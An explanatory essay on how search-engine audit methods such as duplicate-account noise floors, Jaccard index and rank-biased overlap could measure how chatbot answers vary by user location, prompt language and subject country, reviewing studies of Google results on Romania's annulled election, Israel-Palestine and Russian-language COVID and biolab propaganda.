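# Auditing chatbot answers across countries and languages with the methods of search-engine audits

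## What is a query audit, and what would one of chatbots measure?

A query audit tests a computer system from outside. Researchers send it chosen questions under controlled conditions and compare what it returns. They have run such tests on search engines for more than a decade, often to learn whether people in different places see different results for the same search. Many people now ask the same questions of chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which write their answers in prose. It is less clear whether the method can also measure how those answers vary between countries and languages.

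Suppose one person in Bucharest and one in Warsaw each ask a search engine "Why did Romania's Constitutional Court annul the 2024 presidential election?", once in Romanian and once in English. The court annulled the vote on 6 December 2024, less than two days before the second round, and people have argued about it ever since. Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026), published on the second anniversary, reports that Brussels defended the ruling while the Kremlin and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised it.

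The pages a search engine could offer about Romania's annulled presidential election differ a good deal. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, summarised the court's stated grounds without mentioning Russia: online promotion of one candidate without the labels that electoral law requires, misuse of social media algorithms, and a campaign that the candidate had declared as costing nothing. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, in *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, said the same events proved that Russia can and will interfere in Western democracies. Verfassungsblog's legal critique, *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), emphasised that the court had declined to annul the first round only four days earlier. Romanian pages also disagree with each other. Novacovici and Hera (2026), in *Anularea alegerilor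 rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*, interviewed a former president of the court who called the annulment a black stain on its history. Ilie (2026), in *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*, reported that the court's current president told an audience the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI.

The four searches could differ in which of these pages appear and in what order. The reader in Warsaw, searching in English, might see the Polish institute first, while the reader in Bucharest, searching in Romanian, might see the two judges first. But each page, such as the interview with the former judge, has the same words in Warsaw as in Bucharest, so an auditor can compare the searches by comparing the lists of addresses they return.

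A chatbot writes a new answer each time. One answer might open with campaign money and another with Moscow. One might leave out the ruling from four days earlier, cite only Romanian newspapers, or cite nothing. The chatbot might also decline to answer. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) recorded Microsoft's Copilot answering an election question in July 2024 with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". The person in Bucharest may also get a different answer if they ask again a minute later, although nothing about them has changed. A difference between the answers in Bucharest and Warsaw is therefore hard to interpret at first sight.

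A difference also doesn't show that one of the answers is wrong. Elbers (2026) recounts in *2024* that Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said in November 2026 that Russian interference was not the legal basis for the annulment, then added hours later that Moscow had nonetheless tried to manipulate the vote. An answer that leads with Russia and one that never mentions it could both be defensible, the first as a political explanation and the second as an account of the judgment. An audit can detect that people in one city mostly get the first answer and people in another mostly get the second, but deciding whether that matters takes a further argument.

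### Testing a closed system

The word "audit" here comes from research on discrimination rather than from accounting. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the United States Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version, researchers send employers two equivalent résumés, one from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha". If Emily gets more replies over many pairs, the name is the likely cause. The researchers change one thing, hold the rest fixed and observe the response, so they don't need access to an employer's private reasoning.

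Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this to internet platforms. Their motivating case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones. In 1984 a federal regulator required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Such disclosure is rare because companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that it would settle much, since a large system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some resorted to feeding it data and looking at the output.

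A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. In search, by contrast, Google handles up to 98 per cent of queries in some countries, according to figures cited by Sandvig and colleagues, so an audit of search is in practice an investigation of one company.

Later reviewers use the definition of an audit from Bandy's survey of the field, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021): "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". *WEIRD Audits?*, by Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), adapted it to systems that ordinary people can use directly and found 176 such studies published up to the end of 2024. Only one examined code, that of open-source news apps. Seventy-eight studied search and 13 studied generative AI, though Urman and colleagues think the second figure is too low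 because people who evaluate chatbots often do not call their work auditing. About three-quarters of the studies worked in English, so the literature offers much experience of querying Google in English but very little of querying any system in a language such as Romanian.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a rare attempt to audit a platform from its partly published code, points out that output-based audits give valuable evidence of effects but only limited understanding of the mechanisms behind them. For example, an auditor may establish that a chatbot's answers in Warsaw differ from its answers in Bucharest without knowing which part of the product caused the difference.

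As *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes the process, the auditor writes a program to send requests to the platform, collects and parses the responses, and publishes an analysis. A query audit can take either of two forms that *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) distinguishes: a scraping audit, in which researchers send repeated queries under varied conditions, or a sock-puppet audit, in which they invent user accounts with different traits and habits.

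The program can reach the platform through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, or through the web interface, the page or app that ordinary users see. The choice matters even for search. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues sent every query in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, their influential 2013 study of Google, through the normal search page because earlier work had shown that search APIs sometimes return different results.

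### A ranked list and a written answer

A search engine fetches pages from the web in advance and stores them in an index. When someone enters a query, it finds the matching pages, scores them and lists the best-scoring ones in order, about ten to a page. Most of the results link to sites that the search company does not own. The score can depend on the searcher as well as the page. Google stated in 2011 that it took account of language, location, search history and social connections, but Hannak and colleagues remarked that nobody outside Google knew the specifics.

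Two searchers can get different results even if the engine treats them identically. Urman and colleagues point out that the available content differs between languages and countries, so the same algorithm returns different results for each. A query in Romanian mostly brings up Romanian pages because those pages contain its words.

A chatbot's answer has a longer history. The company that runs the product places hidden instructions in front of the user's question, telling the model how to behave and sometimes supplying facts such as the date. "Model" here means only the language model inside the chatbot, the part that produces text. The model takes in the instructions and the question together and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then draws one of them at random, in proportion to probabilities of that kind, adds it to the text, and has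 the model compute a new set of probabilities for the word after that. If *x* is everything the model received and the answer consists of the words *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on, the chance of getting that exact answer is

P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The probability of each word depends on the words already drawn, so an early random choice can change the rest of the answer. Suppose that after "The court annulled the election because of" the model gives "undeclared" a probability of 0.5 and "Russian" 0.3 (the numbers are invented). If we ask the question ten times, about five answers will start with campaign money and three with Russia, and each will go on to develop the theme it started with.

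Many chatbots can also search the web. The product sends a query to a search engine and adds the retrieved pages to the model's input, so anything that alters search results can alter the answer too. Filters may also check the question or the draft answer and replace the answer with a stock refusal, which Stanusch and colleagues call "active moderation". They inferred from the code of Copilot's web page that Microsoft had added such a filter for election prompts in May 2024. These refusals looked deterministic, unlike the rest of what a chatbot writes. Some parts of the product are therefore much more consistent than others, which makes them easier to audit.

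This is also why the way researchers submit their queries matters more for chatbots than it did for search. A researcher who uses the API usually reaches the model without the consumer app's hidden instructions and without some of its filters. The results describe the model but may not reflect what a person in Bucharest reads on a phone.

Search engines and chatbots have meanwhile been merging. In July 2026, Google's chief executive described Search as one experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode, two features that show searchers generated text (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). For an auditor, the important difference is between a ranked list of existing pages and newly written text, and a single Google page can now contain both.

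### User location, prompt language and subject country

The question "How do chatbot answers differ between countries?" can refer to where the user is, which language the user writes in, or which country the question is about. In the Romanian example, each of these can vary while the other two stay fixed.

| What changes | User location | Prompt language | Subject country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | Bucharest | Romanian | Romania |
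| User location | Warsaw | Romanian | Romania |
| Prompt language | Bucharest | English | Romania |
| Subject country | Bucharest | Romanian | Austria, where a court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 |

The second row covers a Romanian living in Warsaw. If the answers that person gets differ systematically from those in Bucharest, something in the product has responded to location. In the third row, the same person is in Bucharest but asks in English. A change in the answer might then come from differences between the model's Romanian and English training text, or from the pages that a web search retrieves. The last row differs from the others because the correct answer changes with the question, so comparing the content of the two answers would be pointless. An auditor can still check whether the chatbot refuses one question and answers the other.

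Stanusch and colleagues did roughly this. They swapped "EU election" for "US election" in otherwise identical prompts, worked in ten languages, and used a Dutch internet address wherever they could. Because they varied language and subject but kept location mostly constant, their design can show that a chatbot refuses more often in one language than in another, but not what answers users in Romania get.

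The most natural comparison, between a Romanian speaker in Bucharest and a Polish speaker in Warsaw, changes both location and language. It shows what two typical users see, which may be worth knowing, but it can't separate the effects of location and language, however much data is collected. Adding the less typical pairings, Polish in Bucharest and Romanian in Warsaw, makes that possible, which is why each person in the opening example asked in both languages.

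Much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating these variables, which even careful researchers can do. Urman and colleagues record a "geographical focus" for every study they review, and they count a country if the study concerned it or if the researchers used internet addresses there that could have affected the results. Their 24 studies for Germany may therefore include both research on German politics and research on other topics that used German internet addresses. This is a reasonable way to find which places the field has neglected, but the counts don't show how often researchers have varied location alone. One study in the collection that did so examined how Google Maps draws borders differently depending on where the user is, and Urman and colleagues coded language as irrelevant to it.

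A service infers where a query comes from mainly by its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Auditors can control this apparent location, which is called the vantage point. Hannak and colleagues ran all their browsers on a single machine and forwarded the traffic through other addresses. Sandvig and colleagues suggested paying people around the world to run the same searches, so that the queries would really come from different places.

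The unit of measurement for chatbots is the run, in which the auditor asks one question under one set of conditions, in a new conversation so that earlier messages can't affect the answer. Answers vary between runs even under identical conditions, and the amount of this variation is called the noise floor. Comparing a single run from each city therefore shows little about whether location affects the answers. An audit of chatbots would measure whether the spread of answers shifts when the auditor changes only the vantage point, the prompt language or the subject country.

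Such a shift could affect many people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. That may overstate the number of distinct people. According to a footnote in OpenAI's own 2025 study, highlighted in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, someone who has several accounts or uses ChatGPT on several devices without logging in can be counted more than once. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, up from 750 million in February, according to The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*.

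Some of the search-audit design transfers to chatbots, and the question is which parts do and what has to replace the rest. A researcher can send one question to a chatbot from twenty countries at the same moment, just as with a search engine. Comparing the answers is harder, because links can be matched by address, while two paragraphs about a Romanian court can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing.

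## How do search audits isolate the effect of location?

Two lists of links are easy to compare, but they can differ for many reasons besides the searchers' locations. Hannak and colleagues developed a way to handle this problem in their 2013 study of Google, and later audits have built on their design. They wanted to test a popular worry that people were getting different results for the same search. The writer Eli Pariser had shown that during the Egyptian revolution some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies. Researchers had barely measured how common such differences were.

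The basic method was a sock-puppet audit, which uses invented accounts that differ in only one feature. To test location, one account searches Google from Massachusetts and an otherwise identical account searches from California. Location may explain a difference in their results, but two accounts that are identical in every way, including location, can also get different results.

### Why identical searches differ

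Google constantly adds pages to its index, so a search at noon and a search at one o'clock draw on different material. It runs the service from many data centres, which don't always return the same results. It also runs A/B tests, in which it changes the results for some users to see what they click. According to a Google help page, time may still be one of the biggest reasons two people get different results, and improvements to the ranking reach some data centres later than others.

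One search can also affect the next. Hannak and colleagues searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", and Google's results for the second search included a discussion of whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii. To find out how long this carry-over lasted, they searched for "test" and then "touring" in one browser, and only for "touring" in another. When the two searches in the first browser were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared about seven out of ten results for "touring", because the first browser also got pages about the Turing test. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers then waited 11 minutes between queries.

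They controlled for changes in the search index by sending each query from every account at the same moment. They avoided differences between data centres by sending all their traffic to one fixed Google address. Unless they were testing location, they also sent every query from a small block of neighbouring IP addresses.

None of these precautions helps against A/B tests, since an outsider can't tell which users Google has placed in one. Hannak and colleagues therefore measured the noise they couldn't remove. In every experiment, they ran one of the accounts in duplicate, with the same settings and the same queries at the same time. Any difference between the duplicates must be noise, and it sets the noise floor for the experiment. Unlike the other precautions, this paired control also accounts for causes of noise that the auditor hasn't thought of. With it, an auditor can tell that more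 links changed between Massachusetts and California than noise would explain, but not whether a particular link changed because of location.

### Measuring the difference between two lists

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which ignores the order of the results. It divides the number of links that appear on both pages by the number that appear on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

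The index is 1 when two pages have the same links and 0 when they have none in common. Suppose a search from Bucharest and a search from Warsaw each return ten results and share eight. Each page has two links that the other lacks, so there are twelve different links in all and the index is 8/12 = 0.67. Some of that difference may be noise, which we can measure by comparing two simultaneous searches from Bucharest. If those share nine results, the noise floor is 9/11 = 0.82. The estimated effect of location is the gap, 0.82 − 0.67 = 0.15. In this example, the gap corresponds to one extra changed link out of ten, not to 15 per cent of the results.

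Warsaw has a noise floor too, and it may not be the same. Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024), in *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, an audit of YouTube search in the United States and South Africa, subtract from whichever floor is lower. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the pages that two identical bots receive in one place, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the pages that two more receive in another, their measure of the location effect is

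min[J(*x*₁, *x*₂), J(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − J(*x*₁, *y*₁)

If the two Warsaw searches shared only eight results, the floor in the example would fall to 0.67 and the estimated effect of location would be zero. The rule is cautious and can produce slightly negative values where location has no effect. It works on any set of items. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) used a similar subtraction on the websites that ChatGPT and Gemini cite.

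Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of links needed to turn one list into the other. For example, turning [a, b, c] into [c, b] takes two changes, deleting a and then swapping b and c. Unlike the Jaccard index, edit distance rises as the lists become more different. It counts a swap at the bottom of the page as heavily as one at the top, although far more people click on the top results.

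Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap partly to correct this. The measure compares the first result on each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If the lists have A₁ links in common at depth one, A₂ at depth two and so on, then

RBO = (1 − p) × [A₁/1 + p × A₂/2 + p² × A₃/3 + …]

The auditor chooses p, between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top of the list. Two identical lists score 1. If p is 0.7, swapping the first two results on one list lowers the score to 0.7, while swapping the ninth and tenth instead lowers it by only about 0.002. In both cases, the Jaccard index would stay at 1 and the edit distance would be 1.

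Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, used click data to set p, the parameter of rank-biased overlap. The first 13 results received 80.4 per cent of clicks, so they chose 0.938, which gives those results 80.4 per cent of the weight. In their data, rank-biased overlap had a correlation of 0.74 with the Jaccard index and −0.66 with edit distance, so the three measures usually agree.

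Their study also shows that the choice of control determines which effect an audit can measure. A browser extension ran every search twice on a volunteer's computer, once in a normal window and once in an incognito window, which withholds the user's cookies. Both searches came from the same place, so the comparison could detect the effect of cookies but not of location. To measure the effect of location, an auditor has to keep the browser identical and change the place.

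### What the first audit found

Hannak and colleagues first recruited 200 Google users from 43 American states, whose browsers each ran 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each query, the server sent the same query from two fresh accounts. On average, the participants' results differed from the fresh accounts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other. This gap is the source of the study's often-quoted finding that Google personalised 11.7 per cent of results. The researchers regard the figure as a lower bound, because participants had to use an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some personalisation.

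Much of the personalisation was local. For example, people who searched for a chain of shops got branches in different places, even though every search reached Google from the researchers' own IP address. Google must have had some other indication of where the participants were, perhaps from their accounts. An auditor who fixes the IP address of a real user's search may therefore not have fixed the location.

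Real accounts differ in too many ways to show which feature changes the results, so Hannak and colleagues also created artificial ones. These accounts ran 120 popular queries every day for a week. To test location, the researchers routed the accounts through machines in ten states and used the Massachusetts machine twice, as the control. Compared with the control, results from the other states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 and an average edit distance of 2.12. The researchers describe this as a difference of about one result per query. However, replacing one link on a page of exactly ten results gives a Jaccard index of 0.82, so an average of 0.91 is closer to one replacement on every second page.

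Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect. Browser, gender, age and search history made no difference beyond the noise, apart from the ten-minute carry-over. In an extended 2017 version of the study, Hannak and colleagues found a slightly larger location effect on Bing, with an average Jaccard index of 0.87. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, returned practically the same results everywhere.

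The researchers also got a glimpse of differences between countries by accident. Nine of the 22 machines they rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received results with British web addresses. They suspected an error in the database that matches IP addresses to places, and stopped using Amazon's machines for the experiment. An auditor can choose the IP address a query comes from, but the service determines which place that address is matched to.

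### Location at three distances

The first audit compared whole states, and it couldn't say how far apart two people had to be before their results diverged. In 2015 Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, in *Location, Location, Location*, took up this question, and also asked whether the answer depended on the kind of query. They used 240 search terms in three classes:

- 33 local terms, such as "bank", "hospital" and "KFC", which they expected to depend heavily on location
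- 87 controversial terms, such as "gay marriage" and "offshore drilling", where a dependence on location would be worrying
- 120 names of politicians, from county board members in Ohio to Barack Obama

The researchers chose locations at three scales: the centres of 22 American states, the centres of 22 Ohio counties about 100 miles apart on average, and 15 voting districts about a mile apart in a single Ohio county. That makes 59 locations, the number in the abstract and conclusion, although the paper gives 66 and 75 elsewhere.

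IP addresses are too imprecise to separate two voting districts, so the researchers used GPS coordinates. The mobile version of Google Search got the phone's coordinates from its browser. The researchers' script imitated an iPhone browser and supplied coordinates they chose, so they could make a search appear to come from any point in the country. They ran the searches from 44 machines in one small block of IP addresses.

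The rest of the procedure kept everything except the coordinates constant. Every simulated phone had the same browser settings, and the script deleted all cookies after each query so that Google couldn't connect it with an earlier location. As in the 2013 study, the phones all searched for the same term at the same time, waited 11 minutes between terms, and sent their queries to one fixed data centre. For each term and location, the script sent two identical queries at once to measure the noise. The researchers repeated every search on five consecutive days, for a total of about 141,600 pages of results.

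The method depended on Google using the GPS coordinates rather than the IP address. To check this, Kliman-Silver and colleagues sent identical queries with identical coordinates from 50 machines across the United States, and 94 per cent of the results were the same. This check is weaker than it looks because the queries came from the controversial class, which depended very little on location, so most of the results would probably have matched even if Google had ignored the coordinates. Stronger evidence is that the user location Google printed at the bottom of each page agreed with the false coordinates, and that the queries in the main experiment all came from neighbouring IP addresses, which therefore can't explain why the results varied from place to place.

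Jung and colleagues repeated the check on YouTube in a way that avoids this weakness. They first assembled queries that responded to location, such as "news near me", and found a gap of 0.18 between Seattle and Cape Town after subtracting the noise. Then they gave bots in California, Paris and Cape Town the same GPS coordinates, in Paris. If YouTube had relied on GPS, the gap would have closed. It was still 0.15 between California and Paris and 0.11 between Cape Town and Paris, so YouTube was using the IP address, even though Google owns YouTube. The researchers therefore switched from GPS to proxies, relay servers that give a bot a local IP address. They confirmed that a bot behind a Cape Town proxy got the same results as one on a machine in Cape Town. Auditors have to run this kind of test on every new service, because a false location that works on one may have no effect on another.

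Kliman-Silver and colleagues found that Google had become noisier. In a pilot test for the earlier study, results from two identical browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998. In the new study, two identical searches for a local term often returned substantially different pages. General terms such as "school" were noisier than brand names such as "Starbucks". About a quarter of this noise came from Google Maps, mostly because one page included a map and its duplicate didn't.

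Location still had a clear effect on the local terms. After subtracting the noise, the researchers found that 18 to 34 per cent of results varied with location and that six to ten links appeared in a different order. The percentages are only roughly shares of the page because they come from the Jaccard index. The differences grew with distance, and the largest increase was from districts a mile apart to counties a hundred miles apart. Most of the differences were in ordinary links, and maps accounted for only 18 to 27 per cent.

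For controversial terms and politicians' names, the differences between places were so close to the noise that the researchers were reluctant to attribute them to location. The exceptions were politicians with common names, such as "Bill Johnson", where Google may have been choosing between several people.

Local terms had both the most noise and the largest location effect, so each class of query needs its own noise floor. If the researchers had estimated noise from politicians' names and applied that estimate to every query, they would have mistaken much of the noise in local results for an effect of location.

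### Searches about Israel and Palestine

The reassuring result for controversial terms came from searches within one country, in one language, on topics that weren't in the news at the time. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) changed all three conditions in *Digital Gatekeeping*, an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict in the spring of 2024. They reported more tailoring than earlier studies had found, but their design differs from those studies in several ways that bear on this claim.

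| | Hannak and colleagues | Kliman-Silver and colleagues | Damião and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Google | Google, mobile version | Google, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo |
| Queries | 120 popular searches | 240 local, controversial and political terms | 27 about the conflict, 27 on everyday subjects |
| Places | 10 American states | 59 points in the United States | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, New York |
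| How they set location | IP address | False GPS coordinates | IP address, through proxies on residential connections |
| Browser language | Not varied | Not varied | Varied from the second stage on |
| Main measures | Jaccard index, edit distance | Jaccard index, edit distance | Rank-biased overlap |

The audit had three stages, each adding a feature to the bots. In the first, the bots differed only in location. In the second, the researchers also set each bot's browser to the main language of its location (Hebrew, Arabic, Portuguese or English). In the third, most of the bots first visited 20 local news pages and collected their cookies. The researchers ran up to ten bots in each location, rather than a single pair of duplicates, and compared the differences between bots in the same place with the differences between bots in different places.

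Damião and colleagues found that location alone had a significant effect only on DuckDuckGo, after they multiplied each p-value by 12, the number of tests in a set, to allow for the chance that one of many tests succeeds by luck. On Google, the p-value for queries about the conflict was 0.14 even before this correction. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that location significantly influences results, and more so for conflict queries. For Google, this part of the audit gives no strong reason to revise what Kliman-Silver and colleagues found about controversial terms, although a test with 27 queries could easily miss a modest effect.

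Google's results changed when the browsers' languages did. In the second stage, the difference between places was highly significant for both kinds of query, and for conflict queries it was significantly larger than in the first stage. On Yahoo, the difference was never significant. Browser language therefore seems to matter a great deal on Google, but the audit can't show how much it matters by itself, because the researchers did not report a comparison between bots that differed only in language. The audit also can't show the effect of the question's language, because the bots typed the same English queries in every country.

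The evidence that the search engines tailored conflict queries more than everyday ones is also weaker than the paper suggests. The average differences were larger for conflict queries, but when the two kinds of query were compared directly for bots in different places, the difference did not remain significant after correction in any of the three stages. The result for browsing history is clearer, at least on Google. For conflict queries, the search results of bots without a history differed from each other by 0.12 (one minus the rank-biased overlap), while those of bots with a history differed from those of bots without one by 0.22 to 0.24. Hannak and colleagues found no such effect in 2012.

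Damião and colleagues set p to 0.7, which makes their measure very sensitive to changes at the top of the page. Swapping the first two links counts as a difference of 0.3, while the Jaccard index would not change. The size of their differences therefore can't be compared with the 0.91 of the first audit, although they report similar patterns with edit distance and simple counts of shared links.

All these measures count two web addresses as different even if the pages contain the same information, a limitation that Hannak and colleagues acknowledged in 2013. For example, bots in Brazil and Israel might each get a local version of Wikipedia. Damião and colleagues tested for this by sorting the websites into categories, such as news, reference and education, and comparing the category lists. On Google, the differences between places remained significant once browser language varied, so local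 versions of the same sites can't fully explain them.

The researchers also assessed whether the news articles favoured one side of the conflict. On Google and DuckDuckGo, pro-Israel articles tended to make up a larger share of the top three results than of the full page, and the size of this difference depended on the bot's location. Both paid human raters and ChatGPT classified the articles, but they often disagreed, with ChatGPT rating many more as neutral.

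## What do search audits find across borders and languages?

Damião and colleagues' bots searched in English in every country, so their audit couldn't show what people get when they search in Hebrew or Arabic. In *Googling in Russian Abroad*, Toepfl, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) varied the query's language and country of origin separately. Theirs has the clearest design of the search audits that vary both.

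Researchers were interested in Russian speakers who live outside Russia. In January 2016, Russian television falsely accused the German police of covering up the rape of a 13-year-old Russian-speaking girl by migrants. Russian-language searches about the case surged in Germany, and Russian speakers there joined street protests. The results those people saw could have depended on their language, their location or both.

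### Russian and English searches from five countries

Toepfl and colleagues audited Google's results for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They wrote four queries ("COVID-19", "COVID-19 truth", "COVID-19 origin" and "COVID-19 conspiracy theories") and a Russian version of each. Every three days in November 2020, a script sent all the queries to Google through proxy servers in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Germany and the United States, and saved the first 20 links for each search. The 11 rounds produced 8,800 results.

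Two coders then read the 1,161 different pages behind those results. They recorded whether a page presented a conspiracy theory without debunking it, which country the supposed plotters came from, and whether the website had ties to Russia's ruling elites, such as ownership by the state or a friendly oligarch. Unlike the overlap measures, coding by hand can show whether readers would learn something different.

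| | Russian queries | English queries |
|---|---|---|
| Results from Kremlin-linked websites | 33.1% | 3.8% |
| Results with an undebunked conspiracy theory | 6.94% | 6.57% |
| Share of those conspiratorial results that blamed plotters from the United States | 35.5% | 5.8% |

The conspiracy theories differed between the languages in whom they blamed, but counting them alone would have shown no difference. Every page that blamed Americans came from a Kremlin-linked website. In one typical article, a member of the Russian parliament suggested that Chinese scientists and colleagues from Harvard had created the virus in 2015, and the reporter didn't challenge him.

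About 80 per cent of the results for the Russian queries were in Russian, and 95 per cent of those for the English queries were in English, which explains part of the difference. Google's policy may also have contributed. In 2017 it announced that it would demote RT and Sputnik, which Russia aims at foreign audiences, but Toepfl and colleagues point out that it took no similar steps against Russia's domestic media. The audit can't show how much of the difference comes from the available pages and how much from the ranking.

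The searcher's country mattered much less, with one exception. For Russian queries, 8.64 per cent of results were conspiratorial when the search came from Russia, 4.67 per cent when it came from Ukraine, and about 7 per cent on average when it came from the other three countries. The searches from Ukraine also returned no pages that blamed Americans. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine blocked the Russian search engine Yandex, two Russian social networks and many Russian news sites. Toepfl and colleagues think these restrictions most likely explain the difference.

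That is plausible, but the audit doesn't show how a block on Russian websites would have changed Google's results. Google may have removed the blocked sites, or ranked them lower because few Ukrainians could open them. Google often favours local pages, so it may also have favoured Ukrainian sites that publish in Russian, which could have produced a similar pattern without any restrictions. Searches from before and after the restrictions would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the audit covers a single month.

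### How much evidence is in 8,800 results?

The study's statistical tests treat the results as independent observations, but they aren't independent because the same pages recur. The 8,800 results cover 1,161 pages, so the average page counts between seven and eight times. A page that stays in the top 20 for one query all month counts 11 times in each country.

This matters most for the smaller numbers. The Russian queries returned 108 results that blamed Americans. Three pages could account for all of them if each appeared for one query in four countries during most of the month. Searches from Russia returned 35 more conspiratorial results than searches from Ukraine, a difference that about three pages could produce by appearing in every round from Russia and never from Ukraine. The study gives a p-value below .001 for that difference, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it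 is.

The finding about Kremlin-linked websites is better supported. On average, they filled about 26 of the 80 places in the results for the four Russian queries and three of 80 for the four English ones, so a few persistent pages can't explain the gap. But four queries about one subject are a small sample of what people search for. Toepfl and colleagues expect similar patterns for subjects such as Crimea and LGBTQ rights, which they didn't test.

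The article also misprints a figure in its test of whether Russian queries returned more conspiracy theories than English ones. It gives a chi-square of 4.64 and a p-value of .496, but a chi-square of 4.64 would mean a p-value of about .03, which many readers would take as evidence of a difference. Recalculating from the published percentages gives a chi-square of roughly 0.47, so the intended figure was almost certainly 0.464, which does fit a p-value of .496. The conclusion that the two rates are about equal stands.

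The queries weren't exact translations either, since the English ones said "COVID-19" and the Russian ones used the word for "coronavirus". Wording can carry political associations even within one language. Brookings' *The surprising performance of Kremlin propaganda on Google News* reported that on 22 February 2022, 40 per cent of the top results for "Kiev", the Russian-rooted spelling of "Kyiv", were Kremlin content.

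The audit ran each query only once per country and round, so its 8,800 results don't directly measure how much two simultaneous Russian searches from Kyiv would have differed.

### Two hundred identical searchers

Earlier in 2020, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa had measured that kind of noise in *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*. They divided 200 automated browsers among six search engines. On 26 February, all the browsers searched for "coronavirus" at the same moments, in English, Russian and Chinese. The browsers had no search history, and the researchers deleted their cookies between queries.

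Browsers using the same search engine still received different results. On Google, and to some extent on Bing, the top ten links were fairly consistent and the lower links varied more. On DuckDuckGo and Yandex, the top ten varied too. If Google's results followed the same pattern that November, half of the 20 links that Toepfl and colleagues collected for each query came from the less stable part of the list.

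Google's results were also noisier in Russian and Chinese than in English. Auditors therefore need a separate noise floor for each language, as they did for each class of query in the American audits.

Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, used the same method from Frankfurt for four queries about the American presidential primaries. Again, all six engines gave different results to identical browsers, and results for "donald trump" were generally less stable than those for "joe biden" or "bernie sanders". They questioned whether one duplicate account, the control Hannak and colleagues used, is enough. Two duplicates may happen to agree when a third would have differed. With 16 browsers, an auditor can compare 120 pairs and measure both the average noise and how much it varies.

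Both studies call this variation "randomisation" and object that chance decides which voters or patients see which information. The audits can't show that the companies randomised anything on purpose, because an index that changes while the browsers are searching could cause similar variation.

### Other subjects and other languages

The Russian-language result also appeared with at least one other false story. In *Algorithmically Curated Lies*, Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues studied the Russian claim that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2022 they searched for "ukraine biolabs" in English, German, Ukrainian and Russian, from Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich. Google, Bing and Yandex all returned more false stories in Russian than in the other languages. Google returned Russian state media only for the Russian searches, according to *Different Search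 Engines as Vectors of Propaganda*, Bruns's (2023) notes on a conference talk about the audit.

Location also mattered, though the cause is unclear. Searches from Germany were more likely to return pages that promoted the false claims. The European Union's sanctions against RT applied in both Germany and France, so they don't explain why Germany stood out. Bruns also notes that morning searches returned more misinformation than evening ones, which is another reason to search from every country at the same time.

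Paramita, Orphanou and colleagues (2021), in *Do you see what I see?*, found a much larger effect of location, in Google's image search. They asked people in Britain to suggest queries for a photographic record of the pandemic, and ran 324 of these English queries as if from Britain, Germany, Spain and Italy. On average, two countries shared only 46 per cent of the first 30 images. Some of the difference must be noise, since the researchers ran no duplicates, but the overlap varied so much from query to query that noise can't be the main reason:

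| Query | Images shared between countries |
|---|---|
| "covid" | 2% |
| "covid hospital" | 4% |
| "covid hospital uk" | 67% |
| "lockdown protest london" | 94% |

The query "Covid hospital" doesn't name a country, and Google seems to default to the searcher's own. With queries like this, changing the user's location also changes the country the results are about. Adding "uk" to the query removes most of the effect of location. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of location alone should name the country in the question.

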